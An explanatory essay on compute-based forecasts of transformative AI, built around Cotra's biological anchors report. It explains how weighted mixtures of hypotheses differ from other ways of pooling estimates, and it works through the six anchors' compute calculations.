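# Weighted mixtures of competing hypotheses in compute-based AI timeline models

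## How training compute is turned into a forecast date

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by comparing how much calculation is needed to produce such a system with how much somebody will be able to pay for in each coming year. The landmark example of the early 2020s is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much calculation had gone into producing it. Because that question has no single answer, Cotra wrote down six, gave each a probability, and averaged them into one distribution. She then used this distribution to estimate when the necessary calculation might become affordable.

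The forecast date mattered to Open Philanthropy's funding decisions. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. Cotra said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that this claim was loosely the focus of the project. If transformative AI could plausibly arrive in the next 10 to 20 years, that would justify more funding for work on AI risk and more specific bets about which institutions and kinds of model would matter. Slower work, such as reaching high-school students, would look better by comparison if the earliest plausible date were 40 years away.

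### FLOP, training compute and transformative AI

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that start out random. Developers train a network by a kind of trial and error. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, gives the example of voice recognition. The network receives a recording and outputs a guess at the words. The training process then compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network does better on similar cases. After millions of rounds, the network transcribes speech reliably.

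Each round consists of arithmetic, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead. The distinction matters because people usually rate brains by speed and training runs by total FLOP.

The totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, more than any other run of 2019. Cotra put the cost at around $1 million. At the same price, $1 billion would have bought 10²⁶ FLOP, three OOMs more.

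Cotra's uncertainty about the compute needed for advanced AI covered about 22 orders of magnitude (OOMs). On a linear axis running up to 10⁴¹, everything below 10⁴⁰ would fall in the first tenth, so her probability distribution is over the exponent instead. For example, the range from 10³⁰ to 10³² is two OOMs wide and might get a 20% chance. The median is the exponent with half of the probability on either side. Equal steps on this logarithmic scale are equal ratios, which makes it easy to translate compute into time. If affordable compute grew tenfold every four years (an invented rate), each extra OOM in the requirement would delay the forecast date by four years. Cotra expected growth to slow later in the century, so in her model the later OOMs take longer.

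Transformative AI (TAI) means AI with an impact on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defined that impact in terms of economic growth. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. The definition leaves open what the software is like, including whether it is one program or many and whether it has feelings. For the calculation, she used the more specific idea of a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about that change if people ran many copies of it throughout the economy. Such a model could be superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others.

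### Forecasts from a single hardware figure

The idea of dating AI by comparing computers with brains is much older than Cotra's report. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs that do a similar job, and rated the retina at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Since the whole brain is 100,000 times larger, Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put its power at 100 million MIPS. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) extended past hardware trends and concluded that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. In the interview with Filan, Cotra recalled that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued similarly, estimating the brain's power, projecting the falling price of computing, and expecting human-level AI around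 the time when a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 or $10,000. Forecasts of this kind tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was more explicit about uncertainty. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, 2028 as the average, and 2018 to 2036 as the range that held 90% of the probability. According to the blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Legg also began from a hardware figure, expecting machines running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020.

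Cotra and Moravec gave similar estimates of the brain's computing power. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, based on roughly one operation per synapse per second. Moravec's was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which is about one OOM lower, though an instruction is not quite a FLOP. Cotra objected that a computer fast enough to run a brain still needs the program to run on it. Training is the search for that program, and the older forecasts had largely left out the compute it requires, so she thought they put too much probability on the 2020s.

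Once the compute used in the search is included, a single brain figure can lead to very different answers. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, roughly from birth to age 32, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. The nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons performed something like 10⁴¹. Either total could be counted as the compute used to "train" a human brain, and they are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Cotra had no argument strong enough to settle on one of them, and she doubted that the true figure had to be near either. Her six hypotheses include several intermediate cases, most of which assume a model somewhat larger than the brain and extrapolate from the compute used to train existing neural networks.

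Cotra also objected to how opinion had split into two camps. One expected human-level AI any day now, because brain-sized computers were already cheap. The other thought deep learning (the training of large neural networks) could never get there and put the date some 70 years away. Cotra thought people knew too little to justify two such separate clusters, and a mixture of hypotheses gave a reasoned way to assign probability to the dates between them.

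### The requirement and the budget

Cotra's model has two halves. The first is the compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute a transformative model would need using 2020 methods, if researchers had a few years to work out the design. The requirement is well defined only if the methods are held fixed, because a better algorithm can do the same job with fewer operations. This half contains the entire weighted mixture and nearly all of the biology.

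The other half is the amount of compute that some developer could and would buy for a single training run in each year up to 2100. It depends on how much money developers are willing to spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far algorithms have improved since 2020. To set a cap on spending, Cotra looked at what governments had spent on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

In symbols, let R be the requirement with 2020 methods, S(Y) the largest sum that anyone would spend on one training run in year Y, H(Y) the number of FLOP per dollar in that year, and G(Y) the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. The probability for year Y is then

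P(Y) = Pr[ R ≤ S(Y) × H(Y) × G(Y) ]

The product of S and H is the physical compute that the money buys. Multiplying by G gives effective compute, a term Open Philanthropy used in a later report on the speed of AI progress for a measure that combines compute with the quality of algorithms. Cotra instead lowered the compute requirement each year as algorithms improved, which gives the same inequality. She also set a limit on algorithmic improvement that varied by hypothesis, so G depends on which hypothesis is true. On a logarithmic scale the three factors add, so one OOM from better algorithms brings the date forward as much as one OOM from cheaper chips or from a budget ten times larger.

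Suppose that in a given year a developer would spend $10 billion, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithms have become 100 times more efficient. Effective compute is then 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁸ × 10² = 10³⁰ FLOP, and the probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution at or below 10³⁰. A year later, effective compute is a little higher, so the probability is too. Repeating this for every year up to 2100 produces the forecast curve. The curve rises steeply when effective compute is growing through a range that the hypotheses consider likely, and it flattens when growth stalls or the range has little probability.

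The model gives R a distribution 22 OOMs wide but uses single best guesses for the trends behind the budget. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, criticised the model as overconfident because it fixed the rate at which compute gets cheaper and the rate of algorithmic progress at single values. In any one run, the spread of possible dates reflects only uncertainty about the requirement. An error in the assumed growth of the budget would move the whole curve, but the curve's width does not account for that possibility.

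Later modellers kept this structure even when they dropped the biological anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the compute requirement another way, then combines it with projections of investment, hardware cost and algorithmic progress to get the probability that the requirement will be met by a given year.

### The 2020 results

With Cotra's best-guess settings, the probability of TAI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to a 2022 guide to her report by the research organisation Epoch AI. The curve passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the estimate had. The curve does not reach 90% this century, partly because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that the requirement exceeds anything her hypotheses allow, and assumed no TAI before 2100 in that case.

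Other accounts give slightly different numbers. Karnofsky's summary gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her bottom line as roughly 15% by 2036 with a median around 2050, enough to support the 10% claim that Open Philanthropy had started from. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post releasing the report, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the report's key charts on social media.

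The model's output is the probability that the compute will be attainable, as Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it. Cotra used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of TAI, which is a further step, because she thought compute was the most likely bottleneck. The history of the field gives her some support, since many successful deep-learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more compute to run them on. But a developer also needs researchers, experiments, data and, as Karnofsky stresses, a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. That is easy for transcribing speech but much harder for scientific research.

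TAI could also come before the modelled date. Several specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could afford to train one model that would do it alone. Cotra thought the model put the probability too high for the next few years, when there would be little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and too low for distant years, by which time researchers would probably have found routes that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. She told Filan that such omissions caused considerable error, but probably less than the uncertainty already in the model.

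The 2050 date now looks too late. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and in early 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that most of the dates under discussion fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

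## What a mixture is, and how it differs from other ways of combining estimates

Each of Cotra's six hypotheses implies its own distribution for the compute requirement, but the forecast needs a single one. Let x be the exponent of the requirement, so that x = 30 means 10³⁰ FLOP. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and implies the distribution pᵢ(x), the mixture is

p(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

where Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. Each pᵢ is a component, meaning what a person should believe about the requirement if they were certain that hypothesis i was right. A remainder such as Cotra's 10% acts as one more component, with all its probability beyond the reach of any budget this century.

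Cumulative probabilities average in the same way, and the forecast for a given year is a cumulative probability. Suppose 10³⁰ FLOP has a 50% chance of being enough under a hypothesis with weight 0.3, and a 10% chance under another with weight 0.7. The mixture then gives a probability of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

A computer can build a mixture by sampling in two steps. It draws a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a value from that hypothesis's component. After many thousands of repetitions, a histogram of the values approximates p(x). Each value comes from exactly one hypothesis rather than from a compromise between two, and most of the differences between a mixture and other ways of combining estimates follow from this.

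### Two hypotheses thirteen orders of magnitude apart

In a toy example, two hypotheses have equal weight. One implies a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 28, and the other implies one centred on 41. Both have a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of each distribution's probability lies within two orders of magnitude of its centre. The second centre, 41, is also the exponent of Cotra's total for animal evolution.

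The mixture has two peaks, at 28 and 41. Its mean and median are both 34.5, halfway between the peaks, where the curve is about 100 times lower than at either one. Reporting only 34.5 would give a requirement that is very unlikely under either hypothesis.

The median is also unstable here. Giving the lower hypothesis 60% of the weight and the higher one 40% moves the mean only from 34.5 to 33.2, but the median drops to 29.9. There is so little probability between the peaks that a modest change in the weights moves the median across most of that gap.

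The standard deviation of the mixture is about 6.8, much larger than the 2 of either component. The law of total variance explains why. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If component i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and μ is the weighted mean of all the μᵢ, then

variance of the mixture = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The Σ wᵢσᵢ² term is the weighted average of the variances within the hypotheses, here 4. The Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² term is the variance between them. Each centre lies 6.5 from the overall mean, so this term is 6.5² = 42.25. The mixture's total variance is therefore 46.25, and its standard deviation is 6.8.

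About 91% of the variance therefore comes from disagreement between the hypotheses. Halving the standard deviation within each hypothesis would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 6.8 to 6.6, while learning which hypothesis was right would reduce it to 2. The split for Cotra's own mixture would have to be calculated separately, because her intermediate hypotheses fill much of the gap.

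### Averages of numbers and models with uncertain parameters

A simpler way to combine the two hypotheses is to average their central estimates, 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. The result is a single number, so it doesn't give the probability that a given budget will be enough. It also depends on the scale used. Averaging the exponents gives (28 + 41) / 2 = 34.5, or 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, while averaging the raw totals gives about 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, because 10²⁸ is negligible next to 10⁴¹.

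Averaging random draws produces a different spread from a mixture. Suppose a computer repeatedly draws one value from each bell curve, independently, and records the point halfway between them. The recorded values form a single bell curve centred on 34.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. It is narrower than either original because a high draw from one curve often offsets a low draw from the other. This offsetting doesn't happen in a mixture, because each draw uses only one hypothesis.

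A forecaster can also use a single model with uncertain inputs. For example, the requirement might be the brain's speed in FLOP/s multiplied by some number of seconds of training, in which case the exponents add. If the exponent for speed has a standard deviation of 2, the exponent for time has one of 1.5, and their errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 2.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 3.0. A mixture can also include uncertainty about which formula to use.

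The line between a mixture and a single model with uncertain parameters is a bit blurry, because the choice of formula could be treated as a parameter with six possible values. But correlation affects them differently. A mixture is the same whether or not the errors in its components are correlated, because each draw comes from only one component. However, if several hypotheses rely on the same estimate of the brain's speed, a mistake in that estimate shifts all of their components in the same direction, and averaging them will not cancel it.

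### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians call this kind of mixture Bayesian model averaging. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) criticise the usual practice of selecting one model and then acting as if it had generated the data. Ignoring the uncertainty in that choice leads to over-confident inferences and decisions riskier than they seem. The older AI forecasts based on a single estimate of the brain's computing power had the same weakness.

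In the full method, the weights change with the evidence. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard rule, which multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that model, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the toy example, suppose a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP is not transformative, but would have been if 10³⁰ FLOP had been enough. The failure had a probability of about 16% under the hypothesis centred on 28 and almost 100% under the one centred on 41, so the weights move from 50% each to about 14% and 86%. The evidence also removes the part of each component below 30.

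Cotra set her weights by judgement instead of computing them from a data set. Like Bayesian model averaging, her method averages across hypotheses and treats the weights as probabilities. It is fair to call the mixture "Bayesian", but the label doesn't make the weights more credible.

That reading also depends on a condition, because a model's probability is the chance that it is true given that one of the models under consideration is true, as *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the resulting tension in assigning probabilities to a list of models while knowing that the true one is not on it. Yao and colleagues respond with stacking, which does not treat a weight as the probability that a model is true. It chooses the weights that would have best predicted each observation from the others. This works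 for problems with many observed outcomes, but the compute requirement for TAI is one number that nobody has yet observed, so there is nothing to score the weights against.

### Pooling opinions

A separate body of research covers how to merge the opinions of several people, such as a panel of climate experts. The most popular method is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions, which has the same formula as a mixture. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that linear pooling becomes model averaging if the experts are replaced with models and each weight is the probability of a model.

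The justification is different, however. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be defended as a fair way to represent a group but not as a good way to use the group's evidence. This would be a serious problem for Cotra if her components were the opinions of six experts, but they are rival hypotheses. If exactly one of them is true, the overall distribution must, by the rules of probability, be the sum of each hypothesis's probability times the distribution it implies.

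Dietrich and List argue that when people all receive the same new information, it should not matter whether they update on it before or after pooling their opinions. A linear pool with fixed weights fails this test. If two experts held the two distributions above, each would revise their own after the unsuccessful run with 10³⁰ FLOP, and the pool would still weight them equally. Pooling first and updating afterwards would give them weights of 14% and 86%. Bayesian model averaging avoids the inconsistency because its weights change with the evidence.

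The logarithmic opinion pool passes this test. It raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together and rescales, so that the total probability is 1:

p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …

where c is the rescaling factor. This is a weighted geometric average. In the toy example it produces one bell curve, centred on 34.5, with a standard deviation of 2.

Plain multiplication leaves out the weights:

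p(x) = c × p₁(x) × p₂(x) × …

If the original distributions are normal, the result is too. Its mean is an average of the original means that gives more weight to narrower distributions, and its variance is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), here 1 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. The combined curve is centred on 34.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. It is narrower than either original, implying more confidence, even though the two sources disagree by thirteen orders of magnitude. The product matches the average of independent draws here because the two standard deviations are equal.

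The three methods agree on the mean but give very different forecasts:

| Method | Peaks | Standard deviation | Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (linear pool) | 28 and 41 | 6.8 | 42% |
| Logarithmic pool | 34.5 | 2.0 | 1.2% |
| Product | 34.5 | 1.4 | 0.07% |

The product gives a 95% chance that the requirement is between about 31.7 and 37.3, while the mixture gives a 3% chance.

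Multiplication can still be the right method when the sources have separate evidence. Dietrich and List imagine climate experts who each assign a probability of 90% to the same event because private information raised their estimates from much lower ones. Together they know more than any one of them does, so the group's probability should be above 90%. If two such experts started from even odds, multiplying their odds gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, while averaging gives 90%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that an arithmetic mean of several forecasters' predictions is under-confident. Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool for experts who share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it, because multiplying would count the same evidence repeatedly.

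Multiplying distributions also requires a prior. If two sources began with the same prior, each of their distributions already includes it, and the product counts it twice. Koliander and colleagues correct for this by dividing the prior out once for every source after the first. The plain product above is right only if the prior was flat over orders of magnitude, meaning that 28 to 29 started out as likely as 40 to 41. If the prior had instead been flat over raw FLOP totals, the same two curves would combine into one centred on 29.9. The chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough would then rise from 0.07% to about 53%, whereas a mixture gives the same answer on either scale.

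### Roodman's objection and the reply

David Roodman, a reviewer of Cotra's draft, thought that averaging was the wrong way to combine her hypotheses. His main criticism in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021) is of what he calls the report's "ecumenical approach". He notes that the report gives weight to several frameworks that contradict one another under its preferred parameter values. Roodman argues that all of the frameworks are in principle measurements of the same thing, the compute requirement, and that the Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one value is to multiply their distributions and rescale. A mixture does not require the frameworks to agree, so he concludes that averaging throws information away.

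He called Cotra's set-up pragmatic and humble, and he was not asking her to multiply her six curves together mechanically. He acknowledged that multiplying two distant distributions can put the answer in the "no-man's-land between them". He proposed treating that odd result as a prompt to ask what the least implausible way is to reconcile frameworks that disagree so much, and whether the answer could lead to a single better framework.

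Readers of the review rejected the premise about measurement. Cotra's hypotheses are rival claims about the same quantity. Each component gives the requirement if its hypothesis is true, and two of the hypotheses may be incompatible. For example, one may imply that a transformative model can learn from short tasks with quick feedback, and another that it needs long ones. On this reading, a hypothesis's weight is roughly the chance that it describes the first TAI anyone can achieve, and multiplying the components has no clear meaning.

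Suppose divers find a wreck that must be one of two ships, one lost around 1690 and the other around 1820. The distribution for the date of the sinking should have two peaks. Multiplying the two ships' distributions would put the date near 1755, when neither ship sank. Multiplying would be correct if two laboratories each dated the same timber from the wreck with independent errors, because their results would be repeated measurements of one date.

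Cotra's treatment of evolution also fits the reply better than Roodman's premise. She left evolution's total as it was and used it as a soft upper bound on the requirement, not as a noisy estimate of it. She could have made it an all-things-considered estimate by scaling it down to allow for how much more efficiently human engineers might search.

Averaging the distributions is right if exactly one hypothesis holds, each weight is the probability of its hypothesis, and each distribution is conditional on its hypothesis. Multiplying them is right if each framework supplies separate evidence about the compute requirement, with independent errors of the stated size, and the forecaster removes any duplicated prior. Most of Cotra's frameworks start from the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so their errors aren't independent and they don't meet the conditions for multiplying.

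Even someone who accepts the measurement view should hesitate to multiply in the toy example. Two measurements with correctly estimated standard deviations of 2 would differ by 13 or more only about four times in a million, so it is sensible to conclude that at least one of the error estimates is badly wrong. A statistician who then assigns some probability to each measurement being the faulty one is using a mixture again.

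Other relationships between hypotheses require different formulas. If each hypothesis described a separate route to TAI that would work on its own, the requirement would be the smallest of the values. In the toy example this is almost always the draw from the curve centred on 28, so the chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough would be 84%, twice the mixture's figure. If TAI needed every route to succeed, the requirement would be the largest value, and the chance would be close to zero. The choice of formula is therefore a claim about how the hypotheses are related, and it has to be settled before anyone argues about the weights.

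### One framework for learning and design search

The reply about rival claims does not answer Roodman's stronger point. Every human brain is the product of both evolution and childhood learning, so the two are not alternatives in biology. A theory that relates them might therefore be more informative about the compute requirement than a list that treats each as a separate possibility.

His own framework models two levels of training. The lower level trains parameters, as when developers train one neural network or an animal learns while it matures. The upper level trains hyperparameters, the design choices that stay fixed during a training run, such as the network's size and layout. AI researchers search over these by trying out designs, and evolution searched over the biological equivalents. A complete run at the lower level, with its huge number of small updates, is one step at the upper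 level.

In its simplest form, this makes total compute the number of runs multiplied by the compute per run. Suppose, for illustration, that one run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure for a human brain up to about age 32. The total is 10²⁴ FLOP if one run is enough, 10²⁷ with a thousand runs, and 10⁴¹, the total for evolution, with 10¹⁷ runs. A forecaster could then estimate how much design search is still required instead of assigning separate probabilities to a lifetime and to evolution, and every total in between would correspond to some amount of search.

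Yao and colleagues give a general statistical argument for this approach. They write that one would ideally build a larger model that connects the separate candidates and includes each as a special case. They accept that this can take a lot of conceptual and computational work, so averaging the separate models remains useful.

The conceptual work is the hard part for TAI, because nobody knows how many steps of design search remain, or how much each step by a human researcher is worth compared with one by natural selection. Much of the disagreement that Cotra expressed through weights would reappear as uncertainty about those two numbers. The unified framework also counts the compute that researchers spend on finding the design, which Cotra's requirement leaves out. A forecaster who used only this framework would depend entirely on its structure being right, which is the risk that a mixture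 is supposed to reduce. Roodman's model could instead be added to the mixture as another hypothesis with its own weight.

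## The six biological anchors and the compute each implies

Cotra's six hypotheses derive compute requirements from biology in two ways. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses start from a total amount of computation that has already taken place in nature. The other four start from the brain's computing speed and depend on how long a model of about that speed would have to train. Of these, the three neural-network hypotheses assume an ordinary network and differ in how quickly training produces useful feedback, while the genome hypothesis assumes a model with far fewer parameters.

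| Hypothesis | Biological starting point | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain over 32 years | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain; feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Speed of the brain; one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain; feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
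| Long-horizon neural network | Speed of the brain; feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Summaries of the report differ from it by up to one OOM, probably because of rounding. Epoch AI's guide, for example, gives 10³² FLOP for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones. The three bands of horizon length are three OOMs apart, so if the middle one implies 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the short and long ones should imply about 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷. Both figures are about halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, so they could be rounded either up or down.

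### From the brain's speed to the model's

The estimate of the brain's computing speed came from Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith mentions in Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* that Cotra's investigation draws on his analysis. His best-guess median is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though only for one type of brain model. In the full report, he warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

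Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much compute as the human brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that used 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s to read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would match the brain in FLOP per subjective second.

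The extra factor of ten is a judgement about how the neural networks of 2020 compared with the products of evolution. Paul Christiano, one of the project's technical advisers, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tend to use one to three OOMs more energy. Cotra also compared models with animals. Based on compute alone, the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than a bee and much less capable than a mouse, and she thought this roughly matched what they could do. She subtracted about one OOM because a transformative model could do without many of the skills that brains needed in the wild. She allowed about three OOMs of error on either side of the result.

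### The training formula

For the neural-network and genome hypotheses, speed is only the first ingredient. The full calculation is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K and α are constants that relate the model's size to the amount of data it needs, so K × P^α is the number of data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes. Multiplying H by the number of data points gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute.

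Cotra derived P, the number of parameters, from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter in each forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into one output. She assumed 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second, which fits how often synapses fire (0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast English speakers talk (about 2.5 words a second) and how quickly people react (100 to 250 milliseconds, or 4 to 10 passes a second). These assumptions give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Researchers have a reason to keep the number down, because models with fewer parameters need less data, so she centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

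For the constants, she used a K of about 1,700 and an α of about 0.8. Learning theory suggested that data needs should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1, but experiments with language models had found lower values. (DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022 later supported a value near 1.) With a horizon of 32 seconds, the median of the short band, the calculation goes as follows:

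- P^α = (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹
- data points = 1,700 × 3.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- experience = 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ subjective seconds, or 660 million years
- training compute = 10¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

This is about one order of magnitude above the median in the report. The two can differ because Cotra gave each of the five inputs a distribution instead of multiplying best guesses, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

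Small changes in α have a large effect because P is large. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 adds almost 1.5 OOMs to the training compute, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 2.9. A tenfold increase in the model's speed, F, raises training compute tenfold directly. It also means the model has ten times as many parameters, and so needs 10^0.8, or about six, times as much data. Each OOM in F therefore adds 1.8 OOMs to the training compute.

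Uncertainty about the model's speed explains most of the width of the three neural-network distributions. Three orders of magnitude (OOMs) of uncertainty about speed in either direction become 5.4 OOMs of uncertainty about the compute requirement, while the horizon adds at most 1.5 OOMs on either side within a band. The distributions overlap heavily because the medians of neighbouring bands are only about three OOMs apart. For instance, a requirement of 10³³ FLOP would be unsurprising under both the short-horizon and the medium-horizon hypothesis.

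### Effective horizon length

Cotra called effective horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. It measures how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Epoch AI explains that for a true-or-false question about a sentence, H might be the length of the sentence. For a novel or a difficult proof, it could be years if the only feedback is a verdict on the finished work.

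Cotra divided the plausible range into three bands, somewhat arbitrarily by her own account. The short band runs from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium band continues to a million seconds, or about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. The long band ends at a billion seconds, or 32 years, with a median of about a year. Within each band the distribution is log-uniform, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The bottom of the range matches the quickest problems researchers were training models on in 2020, and the top exceeds the time a person in ancestral conditions needed to grow up and have children.

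Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the claim that a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to make the economy grow ten times as fast. Standard training methods are far less efficient. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while human professionals reach AlphaStar's level in a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

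She doubted that researchers could write an algorithm by hand that learns as efficiently as people do. She thought they would more likely use an inefficient algorithm to search for a model that learns efficiently by its own methods, a process called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar when it selected animals that were good at learning. Feedback arrived roughly once per generation, after months or years. If it takes that long to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one, H should be months or years too.

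However, there are ways to get useful feedback sooner. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Researchers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate that decision directly. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones. A network that has learned the rules of addition on small numbers may be able to add large ones. A match of the video game Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained its system with a horizon of about two minutes, because superb short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected such methods to work better by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that her model did not make short horizons more probable over time, as a more accurate one would.

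Most real tasks combine skills with different horizons, and a few skills with long horizons can dominate the average. If 99% of data points last one second and 1% last 10,000 seconds, the average is 101 seconds. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the rest goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. With q = 0.8 the effective horizon is 15 minutes, and with q = 0.2 it is 4.4 years, which requires five orders of magnitude more training compute. She was very unsure which value was closer to the truth.

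Astral Codex Ten's retrospective tries to narrow the range with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. By early 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was progressing through those that take hours, so the retrospective rules out the short horizon. It also considers a horizon of years unlikely, because people can split most long projects into parts that take less than a year.

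This argument conflates METR's measure, which describes what a finished model can do, with H, which describes how much experience each data point takes during training. A model that learned from quick feedback might still complete a task that takes a person a day if its skills carry over, which is one of the ways Cotra thought a short horizon could be enough. Progress on METR's tasks is relevant to whether skills carry over, but it isn't a direct measure of H.

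### The genome hypothesis

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes, or 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, yet it guides the growth of a brain with at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Evolution searched over these compact instructions, not every possible way to wire a brain. If researchers could do the same, they would have far fewer parameters to train. Under the genome hypothesis, Cotra kept F at 10¹⁶ and set P to 7.5 × 10⁸, with about three OOMs of uncertainty on either side. She put H between 1 and 32 years because the search would be for something that evolution selected over whole generations.

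Compared with the long-horizon neural network, this cuts the number of parameters by 5.6 OOMs. Data needs grow with P^0.8, so the cut saves about 4.5 OOMs of compute, and the somewhat longer horizon adds back about 0.7. The median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, close to the medium-horizon figure even though each data point takes years. The distribution is narrower than those for neural networks, mainly because the number of parameters no longer depends on the uncertain speed of the brain. Uncertainty about α also matters less, since networks of about this size already existed.

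Cotra doubted that anyone could soon build such a compact model. Each parameter would have to be used in more than ten million operations per subjective second, compared with at most about 1,000 in her ordinary networks. Researchers would need either to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain or to invent something equally good. Even then, nobody knew whether standard training could search through such a design. She found another reading of the hypothesis more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary network and the genome indicates how much of its training data must be long-horizon.

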